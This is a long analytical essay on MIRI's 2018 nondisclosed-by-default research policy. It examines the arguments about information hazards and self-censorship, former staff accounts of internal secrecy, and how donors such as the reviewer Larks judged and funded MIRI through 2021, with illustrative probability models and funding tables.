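Soares admitted that the hazard would matter less if deep learning was already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, because MIRI's concepts would have little time to influence capabilities research. Most of the value of the research would then come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Many people at MIRI thought this scenario was at least plausible, but they disagreed about the timing, and Soares was not comfortable with a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

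That worry is sensible, but a policy of delay has the opposite weakness, because it loses much of the benefit if AGI comes soon. Suppose that a dangerous finding would then do only 5 points of harm, and that even a short wait would destroy 60% of the benefit because so little time remains. Publishing now is then worth 8.5 points and waiting 3.6. If AGI is far off, the original table applies, and waiting is worth 6.3 points and publishing 4. On these numbers, MIRI should wait only if it is at least 68% sure that AGI is far off. If a dangerous finding would do 500 points of harm in a world where AGI is far off, a probability of about 10% is enough to justify waiting. The decision depends almost entirely on how harmful one thinks MIRI's best ideas could be, and outsiders had no way to estimate that.

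In 2026 the case that Soares treated as uncertain looks much more like the real one. The most capable AI systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they became so capable without any new foundations from MIRI. MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach in its 2024 mission and strategy update. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it wrote that the leading labs "are explicitly rushing to create superintelligence" and that the world needs to stop them through international coordination. If MIRI believes this, it has much less reason to worry that an abstract paper from 2018 would have decisively helped the labs.

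MIRI did not necessarily lose much by keeping quiet. Its leaders gave up on the main line of the 2017 program in 2020, and the research was an attempt to avoid the method that went on to dominate the field. Even sound results would have needed a lot of adaptation before anyone could apply them to deep learning, whether to make it safer or more powerful. Outside researchers might have learned more from the failures, by seeing which alternatives to gradient descent MIRI had tried and where they had broken down. The hazard argument gives much less reason to hide those failures.

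## The argument that unpublished research goes faster

MIRI also wanted secrecy because it expected its researchers to make more progress. Soares predicted a "significant net speed-up" from the policy. He wrote that MIRI was in a hurry because its concepts had to reach AI developers before somebody built AGI. He argued that researchers avoid ideas they might later have to hide, that explaining ideas to outsiders takes time, and that thinking about an audience distorts early work.

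The most unusual claim is that nondisclosure reduces self-censorship, and Soares seems to have given it the most weight. He reported that many researchers, himself included, shied away from new ideas when they had not yet worked out whether those ideas might help somebody build more powerful AI. He thought they were avoiding a wide area that might well contain most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. If research is private by default, people can explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it.

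This claim depends only on researchers believing in information hazards. An unfounded fear inhibits a researcher as much as a sound one, so Soares could be right about self-censorship even if all of MIRI's findings were harmless. In that case, though, MIRI could have solved the problem with fewer drawbacks by convincing its researchers that they had little to fear. Instead, it encouraged them to presume danger, an attitude Soares called a conservative security mindset, and so helped create the inhibition that its policy relieved.

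The claim about writing time would also hold for entirely harmless research. Soares thought that sharing half-formed ideas took many hours and did outsiders little good. One MIRI supporter recalled that hardly anybody read or built on a stack of formal-looking papers MIRI had prepared for a conference in Puerto Rico. But the hours are not all wasted, since Soares also wrote that the logical induction team became less confused while writing their paper. And a group that wants to save this time can write less without keeping secrets.

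The worry about an audience would hold for harmless research too. A researcher who expects readers keeps translating new ideas into terms those readers already use, and may never find a better way to divide up the problem. Soares gave his own academic papers as an example. He knew of no place in AI to publish a result of the form "we used to be confused about this, and now we are a little less confused", so his papers did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about. Still, he said that MIRI did not consider the extra focus a major reason for secrecy on its own. MIRI had also begun telling researchers to worry less about a wide audience in their *public* work. If that advice helps, researchers can get much of the benefit without secrecy.

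So only self-censorship gives MIRI a reason to keep research secret, as opposed to writing it up late or badly.

### The closed rooms

MIRI's evidence for self-censorship came from research retreats and rooms it had declared closed. Everyone in them knew that nothing would get out, except perhaps after a long and irritating process and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and brainstormed more widely. Soares did not say how many people took part or what they produced.

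People can usually tell whether they feel inhibited, so these reports are decent evidence that some of MIRI's researchers did. They are much weaker evidence that secrecy sped up the research. A retreat also takes people away from their email and puts them in a house with colleagues they like, so they might well have brainstormed just as freely at an open one. The participants also knew how the closed rooms were supposed to help them. To isolate the effect of secrecy, MIRI would have needed open retreats of the same length with the same people, and someone to rate the ideas without knowing which kind of retreat they came from. Even the claim that brainstorming went further is hard to interpret, because a wider search also turns up more bad ideas.

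Some support came from outside MIRI. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong that linked to the announcement, David Manheim wrote that the passage on self-censorship resonated with him because biosecurity has a similar problem. People in that field avoid publicly discussing how to prevent the threats that worry them, in case they give somebody ideas. Manheim thought that keeping what you think about separate from what you discuss has a real downside.

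He is probably right, but a secrecy policy only changes where researchers have to watch their words. MIRI's researchers could speak more freely at work but had to be more careful everywhere else. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the undisclosed research, invited the public to question him in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), but warned at the start that he couldn't answer many questions about that work.

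### Faraday, Grothendieck and stealth startups

Soares had no controlled comparison, so he relied on history. His main example was again the journals that Faraday filled with notes and diagrams because he could not express his intuitions any other way. Soares argued that Faraday did not need to promote these intuitions, since he could wait until somebody like Maxwell had condensed them.

That is a good reason not to advertise rough work, but not a good reason to withhold it. Maxwell found his equations by reading the experiments Faraday had published. He was a stranger to Faraday, a generation younger, and had mathematical training that Faraday lacked. Under MIRI's rule, someone in Maxwell's position would have had to join MIRI before he could read the work, though Soares did invite such people to get in touch and consider joining. Soares's other example, Archimedes, supports his case even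 less. Archimedes could do useful work in calculus thousands of years before people could easily teach it to each other, but Soares himself wrote that both fields grew quickly only once many researchers could share the ideas accurately.

Soares also observed that early scientific work has often come from people who were solitary or lived far from others in their field. Historians seldom write about solitary people who achieved nothing, so this evidence is hard to weigh. The outsider who reviewed alignment charities every year pointed out that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work.

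Ben Pace made the best case for focus in the comments on LessWrong. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked in isolation from 1945 to 1948 and believed this taught him to trust his own judgment. Grothendieck learned to ask what a word like "volume" really meant when everyone around him treated the answer as obvious. Many of the mathematicians he met later were quicker than he was. He thought they had done beautiful things within a framework they never questioned, but had not left a very deep mark on the subject. Pace concluded that MIRI's decision was quite sensible and that its passage on focus seemed "trivially correct".

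But Grothendieck was praising independence from any group's consensus, including that of a group he belonged to. A closed institute protects its staff from the fashions of the wider field but not from its own, which probably grow stronger when nobody from outside can argue with them. Grothendieck also joined the world of mathematics after three years alone, whereas MIRI's policy had no end date.

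The analogy with startups has a similar weakness. Soares wrote that many founders had found it tremendously useful to work in stealth mode (developing a product before telling the public about it) and to take money from people other than outside venture capitalists. This evidence again consists of people's own accounts of what helped them. More importantly, a startup comes out of stealth when it launches, and customers then decide whether the product is worth paying for. MIRI had not planned a launch, and its donors were not going to use its research.

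### The price MIRI expected to pay

Soares acknowledged several disadvantages. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them. Researchers elsewhere would no longer benefit from its insights as they arose. MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and other outsiders. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also create social and administrative problems.

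MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and they were the reason it had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018, however, it felt less need for outreach and had more money. It promised to work hard on recruitment, and Soares was not very worried about the loss to other researchers. He thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the other three drawbacks (less feedback, less funding and more overhead). Donations did suffer, but MIRI reported that its 2019 fundraiser still brought in $601,120, including matching funds.

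Recruitment took up much of the time that secrecy was supposed to save. In the summer of 2018, MIRI hosted 6 interns and 30 summer fellows, and it ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists who might want to work on AI risk. By late 2019, Shlegeris was spending about half his time on recruitment and outreach. He taught at the workshops, did most of the technical interviews for engineers and managed a grant program for people retraining in AI safety. MIRI was growing and would have needed some of this work anyway, but published research also attracts recruits without taking up half of a researcher's time.

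Donald Hobson, another commenter on LessWrong, thought MIRI had overlooked future recruits. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to find out whether they were suited to it and to start thinking along the right lines. He suggested posting material once MIRI understood it well enough to be confident that it was safe. He wrote that rough scraps would do, because dedicated people would read them anyway. Posting scraps would have answered Soares's complaint about writing time quite well.

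A simple model shows how large these effects would have to be. Suppose that publishing takes up a share *w* of researchers' time, and that self-censorship costs them a share *s* of what they would otherwise achieve in the time that remains. Suppose also that outside criticism spares them a share *c* of the research they would need to reach a result on their own, for example by exposing a dead end early. Open research then gets there sooner when

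1 − *c* < (1 − *w*) × (1 − *s*)

If a group spends a fifth of its time on write-ups and its researchers do not censor themselves, it should publish whenever criticism spares them more than a fifth of the work. If self-censorship reduces their remaining output by a quarter, criticism has to spare them more than two-fifths of the work, and if it halves that output, more than three-fifths. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out recruitment, funding and any help to other groups, which all count in favor of publishing. But it does show why Soares needed the claim about self-censorship, since fairly ordinary criticism would make up for the writing time alone.

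### What outsiders could have caught

MIRI's published work gives some idea of how useful outside criticism can be. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had already found gaps in one proof. In 2019, the outsider who reviewed alignment charities considered two critiques of MIRI's decision theory by academic philosophers. He thought their objections to the theory itself mostly failed, which he counted in MIRI's favor, but the critiques convinced him that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were attacking. He added that MIRI's isolation from academia had probably got worse under the secrecy policy.

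The last part was a guess, and MIRI could reply that a leading philosophy journal had just accepted one of its decision theory papers. More importantly, the philosophers could correct MIRI's reading of their field only because MIRI had published its decision theory. If its researchers had misunderstood someone else's work in the same way while working on the 2017 program, no specialist could have told them.

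A defender of MIRI argued that it lost very little by not publishing, because few people had checked its work even when it was open. A handful of outsiders, including Christiano, had engaged with it seriously, and they mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. The defender doubted that they would ever have proved that it must fail. This fairly describes how little attention MIRI received, but a research group can learn a lot from a critic who keeps asking why its plan should work. Nobody can know whether such questions would have ended the 2017 program sooner, but if they had ended it even one year earlier, they would have justified many months spent on write-ups.

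Another commenter on LessWrong, who broadly supported MIRI's approach, argued for independent teams by citing a NASA practice. According to the description he quoted, NASA has sometimes given three teams the same specification and had each write the software separately. The finished system runs all three versions and uses the majority result, because three teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. He thought several alignment teams might protect each other from fatal oversights in this way. Teams that never see each other's work can't copy each other's errors, but someone has to see all the results to compare them.

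Secrecy could also slow down people outside MIRI. A student planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI system's agency wrote that duplicating insights MIRI already had would be frustrating, though the student understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that people also hesitate to propose strange ideas because they imagine that MIRI has already tried something similar, failed, and never written up the failure. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, MIRI's secrecy caused the same kind of inhibition in other researchers that it was supposed to reduce in MIRI's own. Conjecture, the alignment company with a similar default, acknowledges in its policy that secrecy can hurt productivity.

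### Secrecy between colleagues

Everything Soares wrote about speed assumed that researchers could talk freely to each other. Former staff have described something more restrictive.

Jessica Taylor, who had proved the central result of logical induction with Garrabrant, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She left before the 2018 announcement, so her account concerns the secrecy that came before it. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she wrote that MIRI became very secretive in 2017 and that she learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

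Soares remembered this differently. In his account, several researchers wanted to do closed research, and a long discussion followed about whether a project could keep its results, its direction or the names of the people on it secret. He wanted everyone to stop discussing this and get back to work, so he told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble". Taylor replied that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and that she had complained about it. She thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

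Taylor's wider account warrants caution because she was writing partly about a severe mental health crisis she had in 2017, and readers disputed much of what she wrote about its causes and other people's motives. But her version of this episode is similar to Soares's. In both, MIRI's researchers had trouble finding out what their colleagues were doing, and an executive became the person to ask. Soares's version also gives an idea of the overhead of secrecy, since the researchers spent so much time discussing it that he felt he had to intervene.

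Several people defended the rule in the discussion that followed. Armies, intelligence agencies and their contractors routinely tell employees only what they need to know, because even trustworthy people sometimes let things slip. People who had done classified work found nothing strange in what Taylor described. Taylor answered that the rule concealed only *who* was working on something secret, and knowing that would hardly help anybody build an AI. MIRI could have let people say that they were on a secret project without saying which one. That seems right. And even if need-to-know rules prevent leaks, nobody defends them as a way to make research faster.

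In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor made the more general criticism that MIRI had put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace, which was a losing strategy for a group trying to finish before everyone else. She also wrote that the information needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary was also secret. That applied to employees as well as donors, since a researcher who doubted that a colleague's project was dangerous could not look at it to find out.

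Similar restrictions existed years later. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* is a conversation about a small team that worked at MIRI from September 2022. Soares loosely mentored the team, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. According to Kwa, Soares would not tell them most of his detailed ideas about the problem because they were too close to insights that could make AI more powerful. Soares saw some benefit in sharing these ideas, but he reasoned that good researchers could manage without them and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk.

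The team was cautious in turn, because it worried that if it discussed its work with other alignment researchers, MIRI's way of thinking would spread through the field to OpenAI and speed up the work there. Kwa later decided that the team had lacked enough evidence to believe this and should have shared more. He said the team was stuck, so its secrets were probably not very dangerous, and it could have used more help from its mentor.

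## What donors could infer from silence, 2018 and 2019

MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy in late November 2018, when many of its supporters were deciding on their yearly donations. Some of them relied on Ben Hoskin, an outsider who reviewed alignment charities each December under the name Larks. He read what the organizations had published, compared it with their budgets, and estimated how long their reserves would last. He likened this to a securities analyst's work, and as far as he knew nobody else was doing it for AI safety. A few weeks after the announcement, he had to judge MIRI, which had published essentially nothing in 2018 beyond *Embedded Agency* and a few essays.

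Larks was about as friendly a judge as MIRI could have hoped for. He had been a summer fellow there when it was still the Singularity Institute, had friends on the staff, and had donated for many years. He valued its mathematics partly because he thought nobody else would do it. A company that builds self-driving cars will run into some safety problems early, in a fairly harmless form, and solve them for its own reasons, but he did not expect that to happen with most of MIRI's problems.

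Even so, the policy went further than he had expected. About a year earlier he had understood that MIRI's secret research would mostly add to its existing programs, but now nearly everything was secret. MIRI's staff were generous with their time and tried to help him understand their work, but he still had very little to review.

### Paying for secrets

Larks saw a danger both in funding undisclosed research and in refusing to fund it. Anybody can claim to have important secrets, so donors who fund such claims will eventually fund a charlatan. If they fund only work they can read, researchers who need money have a reason to publish dangerous findings. Larks thought MIRI was the sort of group that might need extreme secrecy, and that if saving the world required secret research, it was not clear that anyone else was much better placed to do it. He even wondered whether it was wise to tell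 the public that somebody else was doing secret research.

A donor who refuses to fund secret research avoids wasting his whole gift on charlatans, but his refusal alone puts very little pressure to publish on a group like MIRI, which by Larks's figures had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve. The pressure becomes serious only when most donors refuse, or when the group is about to run out of money. So each donor can sensibly refuse even if donors as a whole ought to keep some money available for secret work. Larks's position was unusual because other people used his reviews to choose charities and might copy his refusal.

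A group that needs money can also respond by publishing its safe results, which donors should want. The harm comes only if the group has no safe results that would impress anybody, or can't tell which results are safe.

### What an empty year could mean

MIRI said it withheld its findings because they were dangerous. Larks pointed out that a group might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything publishable, because its researchers enjoyed fooling themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something bad and did not want to be caught.

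Only the last of these requires dishonesty. Self-deception is probably the hardest for outsiders to rule out, because people who overrate their secrets can be clever, hardworking and sincere. In his 2019 review, Larks granted that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. That helps donors only a little, because they want to know whether the work is actually important.

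If a group announces a secrecy policy after a quiet year, it may be making excuses. This is less of a concern when the group announces the policy before a project starts, because it does not yet know whether it will have anything to show. MIRI falls somewhere in between. It announced its policy at the end of a year in which it had published very little, but Larks had known since about 2017 that some of MIRI's work would be secret.

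Some invented numbers can illustrate how much a donor should infer from silence. Suppose there are 200 research groups, half of them productive, and all of them publish openly. If 10% of the productive groups and 70% of the unproductive ones have nothing to show in a given year, then 10 productive and 70 unproductive groups will be silent. A silent group therefore has a 12.5% chance of being productive, compared with 50% for a group picked at random.

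If a group's secrecy policy would keep it silent whether or not it had found anything, its silence carries no information, and the donor is left with the even odds he started from. But the decision to adopt the policy may be informative. For example, if 10 of the productive groups and 20 of the unproductive ones adopt it, only a third of the secretive groups are productive.

| What the donor sees | Productive groups that fit (of 100) | Unproductive groups that fit (of 100) | Chance that the group is productive |
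|---|---|---|---|
| An open group publishes nothing | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |
| An open group publishes something | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| A group is secretive, and both kinds are equally likely to be | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A group is secretive, and unproductive groups are twice as likely to be | 10 | 20 | 33% |

In general, the donor multiplies his initial odds that a group is productive by the ratio of the share of productive groups that would behave this way to the share of unproductive groups that would.

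Donors therefore could not infer from MIRI's silence that it almost certainly had no results, as they could with an ordinary group. But a donor who ignores the policy is assuming that good and bad groups are equally likely to adopt one, and nobody knows whether they are. An unproductive group gains more from secrecy because it loses nothing by hiding its results, but if MIRI was right about information hazards, groups with deep results have more to hide. MIRI was almost alone in having such a policy, so donors had no record of similar groups to consult.

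The starting odds matter at least as much. Larks had long been impressed by MIRI's research. A donor who was 80% confident that MIRI was productive, and who thought unproductive groups were twice as likely as productive ones to adopt a nondisclosure policy, would still be 67% confident after learning of the policy. But this confidence came from older papers, and the 2017 program had new staff and a different method, so those papers became a worse guide to MIRI's current work with each silent year.

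Even a donor who thinks a secretive group is probably productive may have a better use for his money. In the example, an open group that has published something is 75% likely to be productive. A secretive group that costs the same and is 50% likely to be productive is as good a bet only if its research, when productive, does 1.5 times as much good. If its chance is one in three, the research has to do 2.25 times as much. Larks might have accepted a multiplier like these for work that nobody else would do. But he also thought that published solutions attract new people to the field through credibility and prestige, and secret research can't do that however good it is.

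### When good groups hide as well

Economists have argued that a group's silence should reveal that its work is weak. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that people reveal everything if they can prove any true claim. For example, five research groups might have work worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. Each can prove its quality by publishing, with no downside, and donors value a silent group at the average of all the silent ones.

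If every group is silent, donors value each at 3. The groups worth 4 and 5 do better by publishing, so they publish. The average of the silent groups then falls to 2, and the group worth 3 publishes. That brings the average down to 1.5, so the group worth 2 publishes, and donors can conclude that the last silent group is the worst.

This result depends on conditions that often fail. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists several obstacles that earlier economists found: disclosure may be costly, the audience may not know whether the other side has any evidence, or the audience may be naive. The second obstacle applies to any group that does slow theoretical work, with or without a secrecy policy, because a theorist who has no result yet cannot prove that she isn't hiding a disappointing one.

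The obstacle that fits MIRI best is that disclosure has drawbacks, though MIRI's case is unusual. If the drawback is the same for every group, such as the time it takes to write a paper, the best groups have the most to gain from publishing and will usually still do it. MIRI's argument implies that the drawback grows with the quality of the finding, because the deepest ideas are the most likely to help somebody build a more powerful AI.

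Suppose the two best groups in the example never publish because their findings are too dangerous. If the others are silent too, donors value every silent group at 3. The groups worth 1 and 2 would lose by publishing, and the group worth 3 would gain nothing. Every group can therefore stay silent, and donors cannot tell the best from the worst. Even fully justified secrecy by a few excellent groups thus protects weak groups that claim the same reason.

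### Whom could a donor trust instead?

Larks considered a few ways around the problem. One was for donors to fund secret research by people of impeccable character, whose moral code the donors understood and trusted. He meant people who follow moral rules strictly, and he did not think that the staff of MIRI, or of many other organizations, fit that description. The worry is presumably that someone who believes the world is at stake may talk himself into misleading donors for the greater good.

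A researcher's good character mainly reassures donors that there is no wrongdoing. An honest researcher can still fail or overrate his undisclosed findings, and he will then tell donors in good faith that the work is going well.

MIRI's major donors could also be insiders who read the secret work. They could then vouch for it to small donors, or MIRI could decide that it no longer needed small donors. Larks knew of no such arrangement, though he acknowledged that MIRI might be keeping one secret from him. Small donors had already been in a similar position in 2017, when Open Philanthropy made a large grant partly because of one confidential review.

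More generally, he was wary of insiders because he thought that inside information favors the people one is close to socially, and that donors who bet on brilliant individuals tend to give too much to skilled talkers. Other people can correct such a bias by reading the research if it is public, but if it is secret, small donors have only the insider's impression.

Larks also asked whether donors could count on MIRI's employees to leak evidence of wrongdoing but not dangerous ideas. Employees might well expose a fraud, but they are much less likely to expose a research program that is making no progress, since they may not realize it themselves and there is no wrongdoing to report. Resignations could be a better clue. By 2020 Larks had started asking organizations whether anyone significant had joined or left, though he found them far more willing to talk about who had joined.

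All these remedies require a donor to know people personally. Larks thought this was right for a new organization, which should raise its money from people who know it well. As it builds a record that strangers can check, it can turn to a larger number of less expert donors, much as a startup becomes a public company. MIRI had already been through this process, but its nondisclosure policy moved it back towards the stage where only people who knew it well had good grounds to give.

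### Larks stops giving

Larks encoded his conclusions in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could first make up their own minds. In 2018 he wrote that he had donated to MIRI consistently for many years because its work was groundbreaking and very hard to replace, but that he "cannot in good faith do so this year given their lack of disclosure". He added that MIRI had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organization, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

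The money would have been a reason not to give even if MIRI had published everything, so his decision doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone. But he put disclosure first, and he had kept giving in earlier years as MIRI's budget grew.

He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and to the small Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). He also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, with no application process. This would let a donor pay for secret research once it was safe to release, but the researchers would need something to live on until then, and they would get nothing for a finding that never became safe to release.

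In 2019 Larks again declined to donate to MIRI, in almost the same words. But a disappointing year did not always stop him from giving. GCRI had planned to expand in 2019, and its output fell instead. Larks donated anyway, in case this was only bad timing, and wrote that he would definitely want to see more the next year. He could be patient with GCRI because he could use its next papers to check whether he was right, but he would not have learned much about MIRI's secret research by waiting another year.

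### Ben Pace's reply

Ben Pace, who had defended MIRI's decision in 2018, wrote a long reply to the 2019 review. He had mixed feelings about the policy and thought it was bad for public discussion and recruitment, but he did not worry that MIRI was abusing its secrecy. He expected its researchers to be working much as before, with more direction than three or four years earlier.

He thought donors had lost little, since few outsiders had checked MIRI's work even when it was open. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and others had worked for about four years on research that he tried to follow but did not understand, and he had mostly wasted the time he spent on it. He felt he understood it only after Garrabrant and Demski had made more progress and explained it well. So he did not mind if MIRI again went three or four years without explaining its work.

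This is a good answer to a donor who wants a steady stream of papers, since most donors would have learned very little from them. But donors don't all have to read the research, because one competent reader can be enough if the others hear what he thinks. When another commenter brought up Open Philanthropy's reviews, Pace said the reviews were a reason for MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years, such as the tiling agents result that Soares had mentioned in 2018.

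That concession is the most useful part of his reply, because donors could learn a lot from even one paper. Take the secretive group with a one-third chance of being productive, and suppose that within three years 80% of productive groups, but only 20% of unproductive ones, would find something both clear and safe to publish. The chance that the group is productive would rise to two thirds if such a paper appeared and fall to one ninth if none did. So once donors can reasonably expect a few safe results, they can again infer something from silence.

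Pace also teased Larks for worrying in one paragraph that MIRI might have no good research and complaining in the next that it was hiding the best research in the field. The two worries are compatible because they apply to different possibilities. A donor who doesn't know whether the research is good should allow for both the chance that he has wasted his money on bad work and the chance that other researchers are losing the benefit of reading good work.

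Larks and Pace also disagreed about MIRI's own account of 2019, in which it admitted to slower progress than expected. Larks gave this little weight because he believed that organizations' reports about themselves differ mostly because some are more optimistic or better at selling themselves. Pace would have been more worried if MIRI had said that all was well, and he thought its leaders cared about saying what was literally true.

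Such candor is good evidence of honesty, but it is also evidence that the research is going badly. Suppose a donor thinks a group is equally likely to be honest and succeeding, honest and struggling, or dishonest, and expects 20% of the successful honest groups, 60% of the struggling ones and 5% of the dishonest ones to report a disappointing year. After such a report, the chance that the group is dishonest falls from 33% to 6%, but the chance that it is honest and succeeding also falls, from 33% to 24%. Pace's reply to the fear of charlatans was strong, but it gave donors no new reason to think the research was good.

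Larks's discount makes sense for comparing organizations, but much less for following one organization over time. If MIRI's style stays the same, a gloomier report probably means a worse year. Pace wrote that without such reports he could not have planned around MIRI for the next five years or so, because it might suddenly announce that it had been coming to see its research as doomed. The 2019 report was a fair warning, since MIRI gave up on the main line of the 2017 program only a year later. On this point, Pace was right to take the report more seriously than Larks did.

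### Vanessa Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, the research associate behind infra-Bayesianism, answered the same review. MIRI funded her research, but she spoke only for herself. She accepted that donors may judge an organization solely by its public output, but not that they should therefore rule MIRI out, since they can judge that output whether or not the organization has produced anything else. She compared secret research to a charity's management costs. Donors would rather not pay for things that bring no direct benefit, but she argued that they should not reject a charity for this if the rest of its work is good enough.

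Her standard can be applied to 2019, when MIRI spent about $6 million and CHAI about $2 million. If a donor gives the secret work no credit, MIRI's public research has to be worth three times CHAI's for MIRI to be equally good value. If he guesses that the secret work is worth half as much as the public work, twice CHAI's is enough. Larks called *Risks from Learned Optimization* an excellent paper, but he used the same words about two of CHAI's papers that year, so by his ratings MIRI's public research was worth well under twice CHAI's.

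Kosoy was right about the principle, but applying it in 2019 would probably have led Larks to the same decision. Her argument is strongest against anyone who would reject MIRI for secrecy alone, and Larks's remark about good faith did sound like that. Her rule also makes his dilemma easier, because a donor who follows it doesn't have to guess what MIRI is hiding, and a group that wants more money can earn it by publishing more of its safe research.

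The comparison with management costs is too favorable to secret research, though. Managers and offices help a charity produce the work that donors can see, whereas a secret program takes researchers away from that work.

Kosoy's research was easier for donors to judge than most of MIRI's. She published the great majority of it and held back mainly early, undeveloped ideas. If she thought a line of research would increase the risk from AI, she did not pursue it. Soares had introduced the nondisclosure policy partly to stop researchers from avoiding ideas in this way. Hubinger's work was public too. But a donor who admired their work and gave to MIRI was also funding its secret research.

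### The reviews of 2020 and 2021

Larks never chose MIRI for his donations again in his later reviews. The table lists some of the public work he discussed each year and his figures for MIRI's finances.

| Review | Public work by MIRI researchers | Budget for the following year | Reserves, in years of spending | Gift to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Embedded Agency* and a few essays | $4.8 million | 1.5 | None |
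| 2019 | *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and a paper by Kosoy on avoiding irreversible mistakes | $6.8 million | 1.4 | None |
| 2020 | Posts by Hubinger, Garrabrant and Demski | $6.5 million | 2.1 | None |
| 2021 | A paper by Garrabrant on inferring cause and effect, and discussions with Yudkowsky | $6 million | 5.2 | None |

In 2020 Larks's reasoning was similar to Kosoy's. He wrote that MIRI seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the small amount it released was strong, but that he could not support a large organization for many years without tangible evidence. After he published the review, MIRI announced that it was changing direction because its main research program had not made enough progress. Larks added a note on December 25 saying he had not yet had time to take this in.

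A year later Larks wrote that the news did not significantly change his opinion, because he had never given MIRI much credit for the secret program. A donor who had counted on the program would have had more reason to change their opinion. The failure does not prove that Larks was right to doubt the program in 2018, since a good gamble can fail. But among the explanations he listed for the silence, failure to produce anything good enough now looks like a large part of the truth for the main program. Hiding misconduct looks less likely, since a group doing that would hardly have drawn attention to its own failure.

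By the end of 2021 MIRI had about $30 million, thanks to large cryptocurrency donations, and was not running a fundraiser, so small donors had little reason to give even if they trusted it. Larks gave his money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers and small projects. He admitted that the fund's public disclosure had been weak that year, but what it had told him privately was adequate. He had also asked the organizations he reviewed which other group they would most like to see funded, and the fund was by far the most common answer.

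This closely resembled the insider arrangement he had considered for MIRI in 2018, except that he was now the insider. His readers had to take his word for what the fund had told him. He also warned them that he had many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose, and told them not to treat his choice as a recommendation.

Larks's 2021 review seems to have been his last. In *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin refers to "the late Larks reviews" and explains that his own survey does not mainly aim to direct donations.

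## Who funded MIRI during the policy, and on what grounds

MIRI spent more than twice as much in 2020 as in 2018, even though Larks had stopped giving and its public fundraisers raised less each winter. Open Philanthropy paid for most of the growth.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Winter fundraiser | Open Philanthropy | Some other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | About $2.5 million | $1.25 million | – |
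| 2018 | $3.5 million | $946,981 | $1.4 million | – |
| 2019 | About $6 million | $601,120 | At least $2.31 million | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $600,000; Long-Term Future Fund $50,000 |
| 2020 | Just over $7.4 million | None held | $4.38 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund $903,000; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $300,000; Long-Term Future Fund $100,000 |

MIRI's winter fundraiser raised more than MIRI spent in 2017, but only about a tenth of what it spent in 2019. MIRI also received money at other times of the year. MIRI (2018) reported that it had taken in about $4.3 million by late November 2018, more than it spent in the whole year. So MIRI could afford to lose some donors when it announced the nondisclosure policy.

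By 2020 MIRI depended heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy. In its December update, MIRI (2020) listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, more than two thirds of the year's income, with $903,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, partly because of this support and partly because it wanted to settle its plans before making its case to donors.

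### Why the 2019 fundraiser fell short

MIRI hoped to raise $1 million in December 2019 and raised 60% of that. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists nondisclosure as one of eight possible reasons for the shortfall. Some donors disagreed with the policy, and others felt they couldn't compare MIRI with other charities without more published research. Several had told MIRI so directly, and MIRI noted that Larks's review had made both points prominently.

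The other reasons had little to do with secrecy. Ether, a cryptocurrency that some supporters held, was worth much less than in late 2017, and some donors said they were waiting for a better price. A change in US tax law had affected how much people gave to charity and when. MIRI had one offer of matching funds, down from three the year before. Its larger budget may have made extra donations seem less useful. Some supporters who used to earn money to donate had gone to work on the problems themselves. MIRI had also been advising people to give sooner rather than later, so some had probably already given. The total also varies by chance, because one to four large donors strongly affect it each year, and many of them give only once or occasionally.

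MIRI didn't know how much each of these mattered, and the totals aren't enough to tell. The biggest fall, from about $2.5 million to $947,000, came in the winter 2018 fundraiser, which opened when the policy was only days old. The policy may have put some donors off even then, but cryptocurrency prices had also fallen and the new tax law was already in force. The 2019 fundraiser brought in about $346,000 less than the one in 2018. It received no gift above $100,000, so the absence of one or two large donors could explain the whole difference.

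The number of donors would be a better measure, since a policy that many people dislike should reduce it even if no large donor leaves. MIRI (2018) counted 345 donors in its 2018 fundraiser, and the 2019 figure was 259, a quarter lower. But MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, and there were many more of them in 2019, so the true fall was smaller, and there may not have been one.

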